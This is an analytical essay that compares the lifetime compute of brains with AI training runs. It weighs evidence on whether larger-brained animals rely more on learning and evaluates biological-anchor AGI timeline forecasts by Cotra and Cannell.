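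How much of evolution's compute to count is hard to quantify. One candidate figure comes from Cotra's report, in a part where she treats the genome's 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes as if they were a model's parameters. She supposes that the model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and that each practice episode lasts about five years, because the search is for the ability to learn over years. She estimates that the whole search takes 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which works out to about two billion episodes, or two to three for each byte.

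Cotra meant this as a guess at the compute needed to train a transformative model, and she was sceptical of it. Nobody knew how to make so few parameters develop into something the size of a brain. By the same reasoning, a model that learns new video games as well as a person would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, and several attempts had failed. The compute needed to replace evolution's work could also be much lower. For example, people wrote the assumption about pictures built into convolutional networks by hand, instead of searching for it with billions of trials.

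### What a network inherits

The same rules have to apply to neural networks, because a new model also inherits an architecture and a training method that researchers arrived at through many experiments. On the earlier estimate for OpenAI, a year's research compute was at least ten times that of the final training run.

The larger share of the compute that a language model inherits comes from the people who wrote its training text. A good typist writes a little over one word a second, so a typist's brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per word. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 10¹³ words. If people typed all of them, their brains performed about 10²⁸ FLOP while typing, 3,000 times the model's own training compute. Some of the text was surely repeated or written by machines, which lowers the figure. But typing takes the least compute of any part of writing. A chemistry paper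 takes months of work before anyone types it, and the chemist spent years learning the subject. Counting the whole lives of a billion writers gives 10³³ FLOP.

People also inherit words, but far fewer than language models do. If someone has heard 200 million words by age 20, spoken at two and a half words a second, other people's brains used about 8 × 10²² FLOP to produce them. That is less than a tenth of a person's own lifetime compute. By this measure, a language model depends on other minds much more than a child does.

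### One comparison under each rule

The table compares a person with DeepSeek-V3, assuming that DeepSeek's research compute was also about ten times its final run:

| Rule | Person (FLOP) | DeepSeek-V3 (FLOP) | Person ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge nothing | 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.3 |
| Charge everything, to the person only | 10⁴¹ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Charge everything, to both | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ | 1 |
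| Charge the cost of finding it again | 3 × 10³³ | 10²⁸ | 3 × 10⁵ |

The model's total jumps to 10⁴¹ in the third row because the people who wrote its text had evolved brains. If the compute of ancestral worms' nervous systems counts toward a child's total, it has to count toward the model's too, and the two totals are then equal regardless of how much either has learned. The enormous ratio in the second row, the one people mean when they say that evolution did our pre-training, comes from counting evolution's compute only for the child.

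The last row is the least certain. For the model's text, it counts only the compute needed to type it again, assuming the writers are still available and know what to write. If a new population had to discover the contents for itself, the model's total would rise to 10³³ FLOP and the ratio would fall from 300,000 to 3. Including research compute would hardly change the ratio, since ten times the final run is only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

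For comparing how much two systems learned, the best of these rules is to leave out the compute behind both evolution and human text. Someone who wants to know what it would take to build a human-level learner instead needs to estimate the compute required to replace what evolution provided. That person already has the text and the architectures that researchers have found, so the estimate only has to cover what is still missing. It could be small if only a few ideas about learning are missing, but many orders of magnitude more than a lifetime's compute if the missing part is a large store of instincts that nobody knows how to write down.

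## Testing whether larger learners rely more on learning

Cannell thinks the relative contributions of evolution and lifetime learning depend on how much an animal computes in its lifetime. He argues that evolution contributed far more than learning in the smallest brains, and that learning contributed more in the largest. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked him where the change happens, since bumblebees have only a million neurons and already learn plenty from rewards. Cannell replied that there is no threshold, and that the dominance of learning over evolution varies continuously with brain size × lifespan, which is roughly what he calls cumulative optimization power.

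"Relying on learning" could mean any of three things:

- how much of the information in an adult's brain came from experience;
- how much of the animal's behaviour it had to learn;
- how much ability the animal would lose if it grew up without the relevant experience.

An animal can depend heavily on learning even when it learns very little information. A gosling is born with the tendency to follow, but it learns whom to follow from the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother. This learning takes very few bits, but a gosling that attaches itself to the wrong object, such as a pair of boots, is in serious danger.

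### Bits in the synapses and bits in the genome

Cannell's main argument is about information. He compares the capacity of a brain's synapses with that of the genome, which holds 2 bits per letter of DNA. He made the comparison for people, but it works for any animal:

| Animal | Synapses (bits) | Genome (bits) | Synapses ÷ genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.0005 |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁸ | 20 |
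| Human | 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁹ | 170,000 |

A table showing which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which has about 9 × 10⁴ entries, and the worm's genome could store this table about two thousand times. The human genome could fill at most 0.0006 percent of the brain's capacity, and only a small part of the genome is involved in wiring the brain. Cannell therefore calls it a physical fact that most cognitive complexity is learned.

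The ratio rises steeply from worm to person, as his claim requires. But nearly all of the rise comes from the number of synapses, because the human genome is only thirty times the size of the worm's. The calculation doesn't include lifespan, so the ratio can't support the part of the rule that concerns time. Genome size is also a poor guide to how much an animal inherits. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) mentions that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, but the lungfish presumably doesn't have 40 times as many instincts.

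A brain may also use only a fraction of its storage capacity. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind Landauer's principle) used memory experiments to estimate how fast people store new information. He concluded that an adult has about 10⁹ bits in long-term memory, a millionth of the synapses' capacity and less than the genome could hold. His experiments tested memory for things like words and pictures, so they missed most of what a brain learns about seeing and moving. The true amount is therefore very uncertain.

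Finally, information that didn't come from the genes may have come from chance rather than experience. Growing axons find their partners partly by chance, so even genetically identical animals end up with somewhat different wiring. An untrained artificial network is an extreme case, since it has learned nothing but its random parameters take up as many bits as trained ones.

### A short code for a large brain

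Zador starts from the same gap between brain and genome but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the human genome can hold. Because of this mismatch, which he calls the genomic bottleneck, the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a complete wiring diagram. A short rule can specify a very large pattern. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to find rules that make a better brain than a grid would.

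Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from such rules rather than from clever learning. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch, and squirrels jump from tree to tree within months of birth. Deer mice provide especially clear evidence because researchers have separated the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents.

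He also explains why natural selection often favours instinct. If one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up, the first loses fewer young and breeds sooner. It will therefore outcompete the second unless learning eventually takes the second to a higher level. Learning can do this when the environment changes within an animal's lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit is. On this account, an animal's reliance on learning depends on how predictable its environment is, and brain size matters only indirectly.

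Zador's laboratory later tested whether a short code really can produce a working network. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a large network to perform a task and a much smaller one as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to its connections, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well a newly built network performed before any training of its own:

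| Task | Compression | Before training | Ordinary network, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing scores 10 percent on each of these tasks. In the video game *BeamRider*, a network rebuilt from a code about 3,500 times smaller than the network itself played almost perfectly from the start. With 4.9-fold compression, a simulated cheetah ran well on its first attempt, and it ran only modestly worse with greater compression.

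A honey bee's synapses can hold twenty times as much information as its genome. That ratio is well within the range of these experiments, so a genome of that size might still specify a brain that needs hardly any learning. The human ratio is far outside the range, and each network had only one narrow task. The method also writes what each generation learned back into the genome, which natural selection can't do. The experiments show that short codes for useful networks exist, but they don't show whether evolution could produce them.

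In The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, Zador presents the genomic bottleneck as a reason why animals need so little data. But in the photograph task, the compressed networks started well ahead and then improved no faster than randomly initialized networks that had reached the same score. In one exception, Shuvaev and colleagues moved only the first layer to a new task, recognizing house numbers, and the compressed version reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a directly copied layer. However, a genome trained on digits was slightly worse than no genome for learning to recognize clothes. An animal could therefore inherit good instincts without fast learning, or fast learning without good instincts.

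### Large brains and long childhoods

If animals with larger brains rely more on learning, they should need longer to grow up. They generally do, and their parents also tend to support them for longer, according to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023). In a study of 1,176 bird species, the length of parental provisioning (feeding the young and otherwise supplying them with energy) evolved together with adult brain size. Ducklings and other chicks that find their own food soon after hatching start with better-developed brains than chicks that hatch helpless, but end up with smaller brains for their body size.

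This pattern fits Cannell's claim, but energy could also explain it. A growing brain uses energy constantly but is of little use until it matures, so a young animal could hardly find enough food by itself to build a large one. Parents that provide the food make a larger brain possible, whether or not the brain is used for learning. A large brain may also delay adulthood by taking energy from the growing body.

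The period after the brain stops growing provides better evidence for learning. Most mammals' brains stop growing around weaning, but the young master tool use and other complicated ways of getting food only later. Many birds' brains and bodies finish growing well before the birds breed, sometimes years before. Van Schaik and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the birds need time to acquire skills.

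Culture might explain why some animals need so much time. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Michael Muthukrishna, Joseph Henrich and two colleagues propose that brains evolved to store and manage knowledge, whether an animal discovers it alone or learns it from others. They simulated 50 groups of animals over 200,000 generations. Each animal inherited a brain size and a tendency to learn alone or from others. A larger brain raised an animal's risk of dying but let it hold more knowledge, which lowered that risk.

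The simulated species fell into two types: those that learned mostly from others and those that learned mostly alone. The correlation between brain size and the length of the second period of learning was weakly positive (0.17) in the first type and negative (−0.53) in the second. In real primates, brain size has a correlation of 0.61 with the length of the juvenile period and 0.69 with social learning, though the latter falls to 0.36 after accounting for similarities between related species. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* cites similar associations between brain volume and social learning in whales and dolphins.

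The change of sign suggests that a large brain doesn't necessarily come with a long period of juvenile learning. But this result partly follows from how the simulation measures the juvenile period, which counts only learning from others. A more serious limitation is that every simulated animal starts life with no knowledge, so instinct never competes with learning. The model therefore can't test whether larger-brained animals have fewer instincts, though it can suggest why some learners evolved larger brains than others.

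### Walking on schedule

Cannell lists adding numbers, forming sentences and walking on two legs among the abilities that brains learn, and he describes the list as almost everything that infants can't do at birth. But an ability can appear after birth through maturation, without being learned.

People seem to walk later than foals or kittens because their large brains take a long time to mature and much of that time falls after birth, not because they have more to learn. Foals walk within hours of birth, kittens within weeks and people after about a year. *A unifying model for timing of walking onset* (2009), a study of 24 species, found that these differences are easier to explain when age is measured from conception. ENN's *Brain Size Predicts the Time it Takes Mammals to Walk* (2009) reports that adult brain mass accounts for 94 percent of the variation in the time from conception to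 walking. A model based on the other 23 species predicted the human age almost perfectly.

Large-brained animals that have to move right after birth manage it by staying in the womb longer. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that sheep and elk have long pregnancies rather than faster development of the brain or its walking circuits. An elephant calf, an extreme case, spends about 22 months in the womb and can usually walk within hours of birth, although it takes months to control its trunk well. Whale calves have to swim immediately, and *Humans as inverted bats* reports that whales and dolphins have exceptionally large brains at birth for animals of their size.

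These animals show that a large brain can come with complex abilities ready to use, but not how much an elephant or a whale learns afterwards, which may be a great deal.

Even in people, practice affects when walking starts less than one might expect. In 1940 Wayne and Marsena Dennis reported that Hopi babies who spent much of their first year bound to cradleboards started walking at about the same age as those who didn't. Practice probably matters more for walking well. Karen Adolph and colleagues (2012) found that toddlers average about 2,400 steps and 17 falls an hour, which would be surprising if the skill only had to mature.

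### Removing the cortex

Cannell places most learned skills in the cortex and cerebellum, and many innate circuits in the older brainstem. So if larger-brained animals rely more on learned skills, losing cortex should harm them more.

A public dispute in London in 1881 seemed to support this idea. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz showed a dog that had lost large parts of its cortex, and David Ferrier showed a monkey in which he had destroyed the motor area on one side. *Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals* describes the dog as somewhat clumsy but otherwise hard to tell from a normal one. The monkey never regained the use of one arm.

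Later work has found a similar gradient. *A robust role for motor cortex* reports that damage to motor cortex in people often leaves permanent weakness or paralysis on the opposite side of the body. Monkeys recover the ability to sit, walk, climb and reach, but not the fine control of single fingers. Other mammals show remarkably little lasting loss. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) reports that rats that have lost almost all of their neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, still feed, groom, swim, fight and mate. But they often do these things at the wrong time or place, and they have trouble learning about places and contexts.

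The gradient is real, but it is weak evidence about learning, partly because older parts of the brain can learn too. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment by David Oakley in which rats missing 98.8 percent of their neocortex needed no more trials than normal rats to complete the first stage of training on a two-choice task. In addition, losing a skill after an injury shows which part of the brain controls the skill, but not how the animal acquired it. For example, the human motor cortex connects directly to the spinal cord cells that move the fingers, and cutting those connections would paralyse the hand even if every finger movement were innate.

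### What bees learn and what babies know

Bees have small brains but learn a great deal, and some of their instincts depend on learning. A honey bee tells her nestmates where to find food by performing a waggle dance, whose angle and length indicate the food's direction and distance. In 2023 Shihao Dong and colleagues set up colonies without any experienced dancers. The young bees still danced, but they made larger errors than bees that had been able to follow other dancers first. They indicated direction more accurately as they gained experience, but their distance errors lasted for life.

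Bees can also pass on a skill that they can't easily discover. Alice Bridges and colleagues (2024) built a puzzle box that bumblebees could open only in two steps, with no reward after the first. None of the bees solved it alone, even with up to 24 days of access, but some learned to open it from bees that the researchers had trained.

Human babies, who have the largest lifetime compute ahead of them on Cannell's scale, are also born with some abilities. Zador points out that they can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them on first sight. Each baby still has to learn whose face is whose. Similarly, Zador notes that the brain cells that mark a rat's location form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest, but what the map contains depends on where the pup goes. Most behaviour probably mixes innate and learned parts in this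 way, so any count of "learned behaviours" depends on how one classifies the mixed cases.

Raising animals without an experience measures more directly how much they depend on it, but it can overstate how much they learn, because they may also lose brain connections they inherited. Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel found in the 1960s that kittens were nearly blind in an eye that had stayed closed for their first three months, while an adult cat could still see with an eye that had been closed for as long. They also found that kittens with no visual experience already had brain cells that responded to edges at particular angles, much as in adults. So the kittens with a closed eye seem to have lost some working connections that they already had. The human brain may likewise need a lot of experience to maintain what it inherited as well as to learn.

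Nobody has run comparable deprivation experiments on animals across the whole range of brain sizes, and running them on people would be unethical. The existing evidence comes from different abilities in different species, so it can't show whether dependence on experience rises smoothly with lifetime compute.

### The argument from heritability

Geoffrey Miller had a different objection to Cannell's view of the brain as a general learning machine. Cannell had said that evidence from psychology and behaviour genetics must fit within that framework. Miller answered that every psychological trait on which people reliably differ has turned out to be heritable, and that a framework that can't account for this has a problem. He also asked how Cannell's framework would explain average sex differences in some abilities, or schizophrenia, which runs in families and often begins in people's twenties.

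Cannell replied that genes set the brain's large-scale wiring and its hyperparameters, the settings that control how it learns. Differences in these settings can make many traits heritable without the genes specifying those traits directly. For instance, height is heritable, so skill at basketball will be too. Similarly, an inherited difference in curiosity could lead to a difference in education. He also asked whether belief in Marxism is heritable.

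This reply is mostly right, because heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences between them. Vocabulary size is substantially heritable, even though people learn every word they know. The number of fingers on a hand has low heritability even though genes determine it, because most people with fewer than five lost the others in accidents.

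For example, *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking* (2025), a study of more than 70,000 infants, found that genetic variants linked to later walking are also associated with larger movement-related areas in the newborn brain. The variants could affect how fast those areas mature, how well they learn, or both. Miller's evidence rules out a strict blank slate, on which genetic differences wouldn't affect the mind, but Cannell never defended that view. The evidence doesn't establish how much any animal learns. It also can't show whether large-brained species learn more than small-brained ones, because heritability concerns differences between individuals within a population.

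### Why data weakens a prior

Statistics offers a reason to expect innate knowledge to matter less as a learner gains experience. Suppose that a bee hatches expecting 80 percent of blue flowers to contain nectar, and that this expectation is as firm as if she had already found nectar in eight flowers out of ten. In her neighbourhood, only 30 percent have any. If she finds nectar on 30 percent of n visits, her best estimate becomes

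(8 + 0.3n) ÷ (10 + n).

This gives 55 percent after 10 visits, 35 percent after 100 and 30.5 percent after 1,000. The inherited expectation has a weight of 10 ÷ (10 + n), which falls from 50 percent after 10 visits to about 1 percent after 1,000.

Data weakens the prior here, and a bigger brain could even strengthen it. If the bee can distinguish 100 kinds of flower and has to learn about each one separately, 1,000 visits give her only ten per kind, and the weight of the prior is back to a half. Real learners can reduce this problem by applying what they learn about one flower to another. Larger language models, for example, need less text to reach a given loss. But the example shows why a rule about innate knowledge should not treat C and T as interchangeable, since a larger brain does not by itself bring more experience, as a longer life always does.

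Some priors also never fade. Bees can't see red, and no number of visits will teach them to.

### Built-in structure and scale in networks

Machine learning has several well-known cases of learning overtaking built-in structure. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced vision transformers and compared them with convolutional networks, which have more built-in structure. The transformers did worse after training on 1.3 million pictures, about equally well after 14 million, and better after 300 million.

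Multilayer perceptrons have even less structure, because every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Gregor Bachmann and colleagues (2023) trained large ones on millions of pictures and then fine-tuned them for each test. The networks reached 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 58 percent on a test with a thousand categories, where good convolutional networks score over 80. Scale made up for most of the missing structure on CIFAR-10, but much less of it on the harder test.

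The Go programs are the most dramatic case. AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games and used board features that people had chosen. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started from the rules and random play, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also had a better design, so DeepMind ran a fairer comparison by training the same network on human games. The network trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within a day. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, then learned chess and shogi by much the same method.

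Large learners still benefited from built-in structure. AlphaZero was given the rules and used a convolutional network and a search procedure that people had designed. David Wu's Go program KataGo (2019) combined general improvements with some built-in knowledge of Go, and needed about a fiftieth of the compute of comparable programs. In image recognition, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that convolutional networks did about as well as vision transformers when trained with similar compute on similarly huge collections of images. The convolutional networks' built-in assumption may no longer have helped much, but it didn't hurt their performance.

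Two studies from October 2025 reached conflicting conclusions about networks that predict the forces between atoms. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and researchers can build this symmetry into a network or leave the network to learn it. Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh reported in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry* that the advantage of building it in grew with data, parameters and compute. Tobias Kreiman and colleagues gave an ordinary transformer only the atoms' coordinates in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors*. With the same training compute, it was competitive with a leading network that had the physics built in.

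The evidence from language models is also mixed. They learn grammar without being given rules written by linguists, but Anthropic credits better algorithms with most of its models' recent gains. If those algorithms are the counterpart of an animal's inherited learning rules, inheritance still matters a great deal at the largest scale.

Nearly all of these experiments increased the data along with the size of the network or the length of its training. They are therefore good evidence that data can replace some kinds of structure, but poor evidence that a larger learner relies less on structure when the data stay the same. In the chick experiments, where each network saw the same small collection of images, the convolutional network did best.

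### Three verdicts

Cannell's claim about stored information probably holds between a worm and a person, because a worm's genome could specify its whole nervous system, while a person's could specify only a small fraction. For animals that differ less, the claim depends on how much of their capacity they fill with learned information, which nobody has measured. None of the evidence for the claim involves lifespan.

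There is at most a loose trend for larger learners to rely more on learned behaviour. People learn a larger share of what they do than insects do, and larger-brained birds and mammals tend to spend longer growing up. But elephants walk soon after birth, bees learn from each other, and inherited skills can work well in a predictable environment whatever the size of an animal's brain. Lifetime compute alone would poorly predict which of two species has more instincts.

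The claim that larger learners lose more without experience is unproven. People raised without language or teaching would lose a great deal, but honey bees, despite their small brains, also never learn to signal distance correctly if they grow up without experienced dancers. Results from neural networks support the narrower rule that built-in knowledge matters less when a learner has plenty of data about what it needs to know.

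## Turning the comparison into a forecast

Forecasters turn a brain's lifetime compute into a date in three steps. They choose a threshold, meaning the training compute that a human-level system would need. They adjust it for how efficient current algorithms are compared with the brain's. Then they work out when a developer could afford that much. The last step combines two trends, because developers use more FLOP every year and better algorithms get more out of each one. Multiplying the two gives the growth in effective compute, and then

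years to wait = log(threshold ÷ largest run today) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute).

If the threshold is a thousand times the largest run and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the wait is three years.

### Cotra's six thresholds

Cotra used six thresholds, which she called anchors, and gave each one a probability of being roughly right:

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
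|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Algorithms learn almost as efficiently as a child | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Half a minute of work per training example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Nine hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A year per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
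| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even evolution's total compute is too small. In that case she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

The lifetime anchor starts from the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP, which Cotra multiplied by a thousand. One reason was that networks needed far more experience than people. AlphaStar had practised StarCraft for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. Another was that human technologies tend to take a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She then excluded the lowest totals. AlphaStar's training had cost only about $1 million, and a company that could have built a transformative model for a little more would probably have done so. Excluding these totals raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸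 FLOP.

The three neural-network anchors together carry 65 percent of the weight, and the only biological figure they use is the brain's computing rate. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the brain's rate, and have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She estimated how many training examples it would need by extrapolating from how data requirements had grown with the size of existing networks. Each example lasts one effective horizon, which is how long the model has to work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The horizon is one word for a language model, but it might be months for a model learning to master a new profession.

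At the short-horizon median, the model trains on 10¹⁵ seconds of experience (10³¹ ÷ 10¹⁶), or 32 million years. That is a million times as long as Cotra assumes a human takes to reach peak productivity.

Real tasks mix short and long horizons, and the compute needed for training depends on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction *q* of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of what is left goes to skills with horizons ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering *q* from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much compute. She found no good way to choose between such values of *q*.

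To get a date, Cotra combined the six distributions and estimated what share of the thresholds a developer could afford each year. Astral Codex Ten summarizes the results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. When she shared the work in 2020, Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### Cannell's single threshold

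Cannell used the human brain's total, 10²⁵ FLOP to within about a factor of ten, as his threshold, with no multiplier for inefficient algorithms or long horizons. He extended the historical trend in training compute, allowing for slower progress in chips, and found the years in which the trend crossed the totals for various brains. From this he estimated a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2032.

He calculated that fewer than a thousand of Nvidia's H100s, which were about to ship, could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year for a few tens of millions of dollars, so cost was hardly an obstacle. He listed three ways the forecast might fail. Chips could stop improving, the human brain could have some special design that networks lack, or companies could decide that narrow systems are safer and more profitable. He thought a special design was unlikely, since the main parts of the human brain also exist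 in other mammals and evolution had little time to redesign them.

He accepted that AGI might need new algorithms, but expected researchers to find them once many teams could afford brain-sized experiments, because testing an algorithm at scale takes a great deal of compute.

Cannell also criticized Cotra's horizons, arguing that her method, if applied to animals, would imply that machine vision in 2022 was nowhere near a primate's. This complaint is reasonable for the longer horizons but has less force against the short ones, which are the natural choice for vision because each of a classifier's answers can be scored immediately. Cotra had made her own check against animals. Her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and she saw nothing obviously wrong with that.

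### Why Cotra's date was late

Scott Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten traces the error mainly to one input. It compares the growth rates in Cotra's model, and in a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with figures that Epoch AI compiled later. The first column here divides the total into its parts:

| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
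| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. Cotra had relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that nobody has achieved. According to Alexander, later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had written that she spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other input.

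GPT-3's training compute was eleven orders of magnitude below Cotra's medium-horizon median. By a rough calculation, growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 20 years from 2020, while growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in under 11. Cotra's own date was later than 2040, partly because she expected spending to run into the limits of the world economy. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model and got a date of 2030.

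Alexander thinks the method is sound and only narrowly missed. But 2030 hasn't happened yet, so the corrected model matches only current opinion, which could also be wrong.

The anchors have been only partly tested. Five years of algorithmic progress at 3 times a year make one FLOP in 2025 worth about 240 FLOP in Cotra's 2020 estimates, so Grok 4's training used the equivalent of about 10²⁹ FLOP. This is well past the lifetime median of 10²⁸, yet no model has changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The short-horizon median is still about eighty times higher. Alexander considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds. However, the length of task a model can complete is different from the length of the examples it needed in training, and compute alone does not yet rule out the short-horizon anchor.

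A reply on LessWrong disputed the idea that only one number was wrong. It compared Cotra's method to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. This works only when every guess is close. The reply argued that including a threshold made up mostly of worm brains was a sign that the process for producing guesses was no longer grounded in reality. Alexander had pointed out that the extreme anchors cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The reply objected that two absurd estimates can cancel by luck.

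The reply also argued that AI had sped up because, since 2024, developers have made models more capable by letting them compute for longer before they answer, a factor Cotra's model doesn't include. GPT-5 used perhaps 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, a little over twice as much as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks the shift to longer computation is too small to matter in a forecast that spans a dozen orders of magnitude. One commenter estimated that it was worth about two years of progress, and added that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

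Alexander is right about the arithmetic, but the reply is right that a forecaster can count longer thinking as algorithmic progress only after someone has invented it. Some people saw the problem with the inputs early. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn tried other settings in Cotra's model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. His most aggressive version gave 40 percent of the weight to the short horizon and 3 percent to evolution, and assumed a model running at a tenth of the brain's rate instead of ten times it. The median moved from 2052 to about 2032.

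### Cannell's dates in December 2026

Cannell's method estimates when AI should match various animals as well as humans. It gives the mid-1990s for a roundworm, 2012 to 2016 for a honey bee, 2016 to 2024 for a raven, and 2026 to 2032 for humans.

The forecast date for humans is proving more accurate than the dates for animals. AI systems now often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026. Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition. Cannell imagined AGI replacing about half the workforce within a few years, and by that standard it hasn't arrived.

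The dates for the bee and the raven are harder to judge. By 2019, networks could sort photographs about as well as bees. But Cannell's table described the honey bee as a "General Robot", and a bee also flies, navigates and lands on moving flowers. Networks are still weak at controlling a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

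Cannell had expected robots to lag because they need affordable bodies and low-power chips. Neither need explains failures in a simulation, where the body is free and the model can run in a data centre. A better explanation is that these models learned mostly from text rather than from movement. Even so, if total compute determines general ability, a system with ten billion times a bee's lifetime compute should be better at controlling a body.

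Vision is closer to the human level, but it is less reliable than single-attempt scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, adapted from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try, but the average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the mistakes, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Cannell had forecast human-level vision for around 2024, give or take three years. That forecast was nearly right about average performance, but models have not yet reached human-level reliability.

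His scale predicted the order of events poorly. It implied that AI would become as capable as a bee, then a raven, then a person, but AI reached expert level in mathematics and programming before it could reliably control a body.

### What passing the human range shows

On the usual count, the largest networks passed the middle of the human range around the start of 2022 and the top in February 2025. GPT-4 passed Cannell's threshold in March 2023. General human-level AI didn't appear on any of those dates, so matching a brain's lifetime compute was not enough to produce it with the algorithms of the time.

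Cannell called compute a constraint on ability and treated each large training run as a draw from a lottery, in which only some runs are general enough to succeed. In his account, the chance of success is near zero below the brain's total compute and rises as runs exceed it. He did not say how high the chance is for a typical run, which makes the claim hard to test. Suppose that 30 runs have exceeded the brain's total and none has produced AGI. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the probability that all 30 would fail is 74 percent. At 5 percent each, it is 21 percent, and at 20 percent each, it is about one in a thousand. Thirty failures would therefore rule out a high chance per run but not a low one. Runs that share the same algorithm are not independent, so their failures are even weaker evidence.

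If compute is a constraint, as Cannell claims, nobody should be able to train a human-level system with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so one success at 10²² would refute that part of his claim. The ​date he forecast could also prove wrong. If 2032 passes without AGI, someone who gave AGI by then a 25 percent chance will have assigned three times as much probability to the actual outcome as Cannell did, and further excuses about unlucky runs will not be very convincing.

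The claim sets only a minimum amount of compute for human-level ability, so today's models would not necessarily be human-level even if their totals exceeded a person's. Under the dense count, no known run has exceeded the human range.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) thinks that no choice of threshold can make the method work, and he uses electricity as an analogy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He thinks the same is true of computing operations. How much compute AGI needs depends on how it works, which people will learn only when they are close to building it.

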